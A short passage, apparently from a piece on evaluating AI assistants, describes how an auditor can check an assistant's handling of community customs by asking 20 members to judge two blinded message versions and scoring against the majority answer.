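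These experiments all use law, which has texts to check answers against. For customs, the auditor has to ask the people who live by them. One method is to show 20 members of a community two versions of a message, without saying which one the assistant wrote, and ask which would cause offence. If 18 choose the same version, the auditor can mark the assistant against that answer. If they split evenly, the community may have no settled norm on the point, and the assistant should have moved to the next step.
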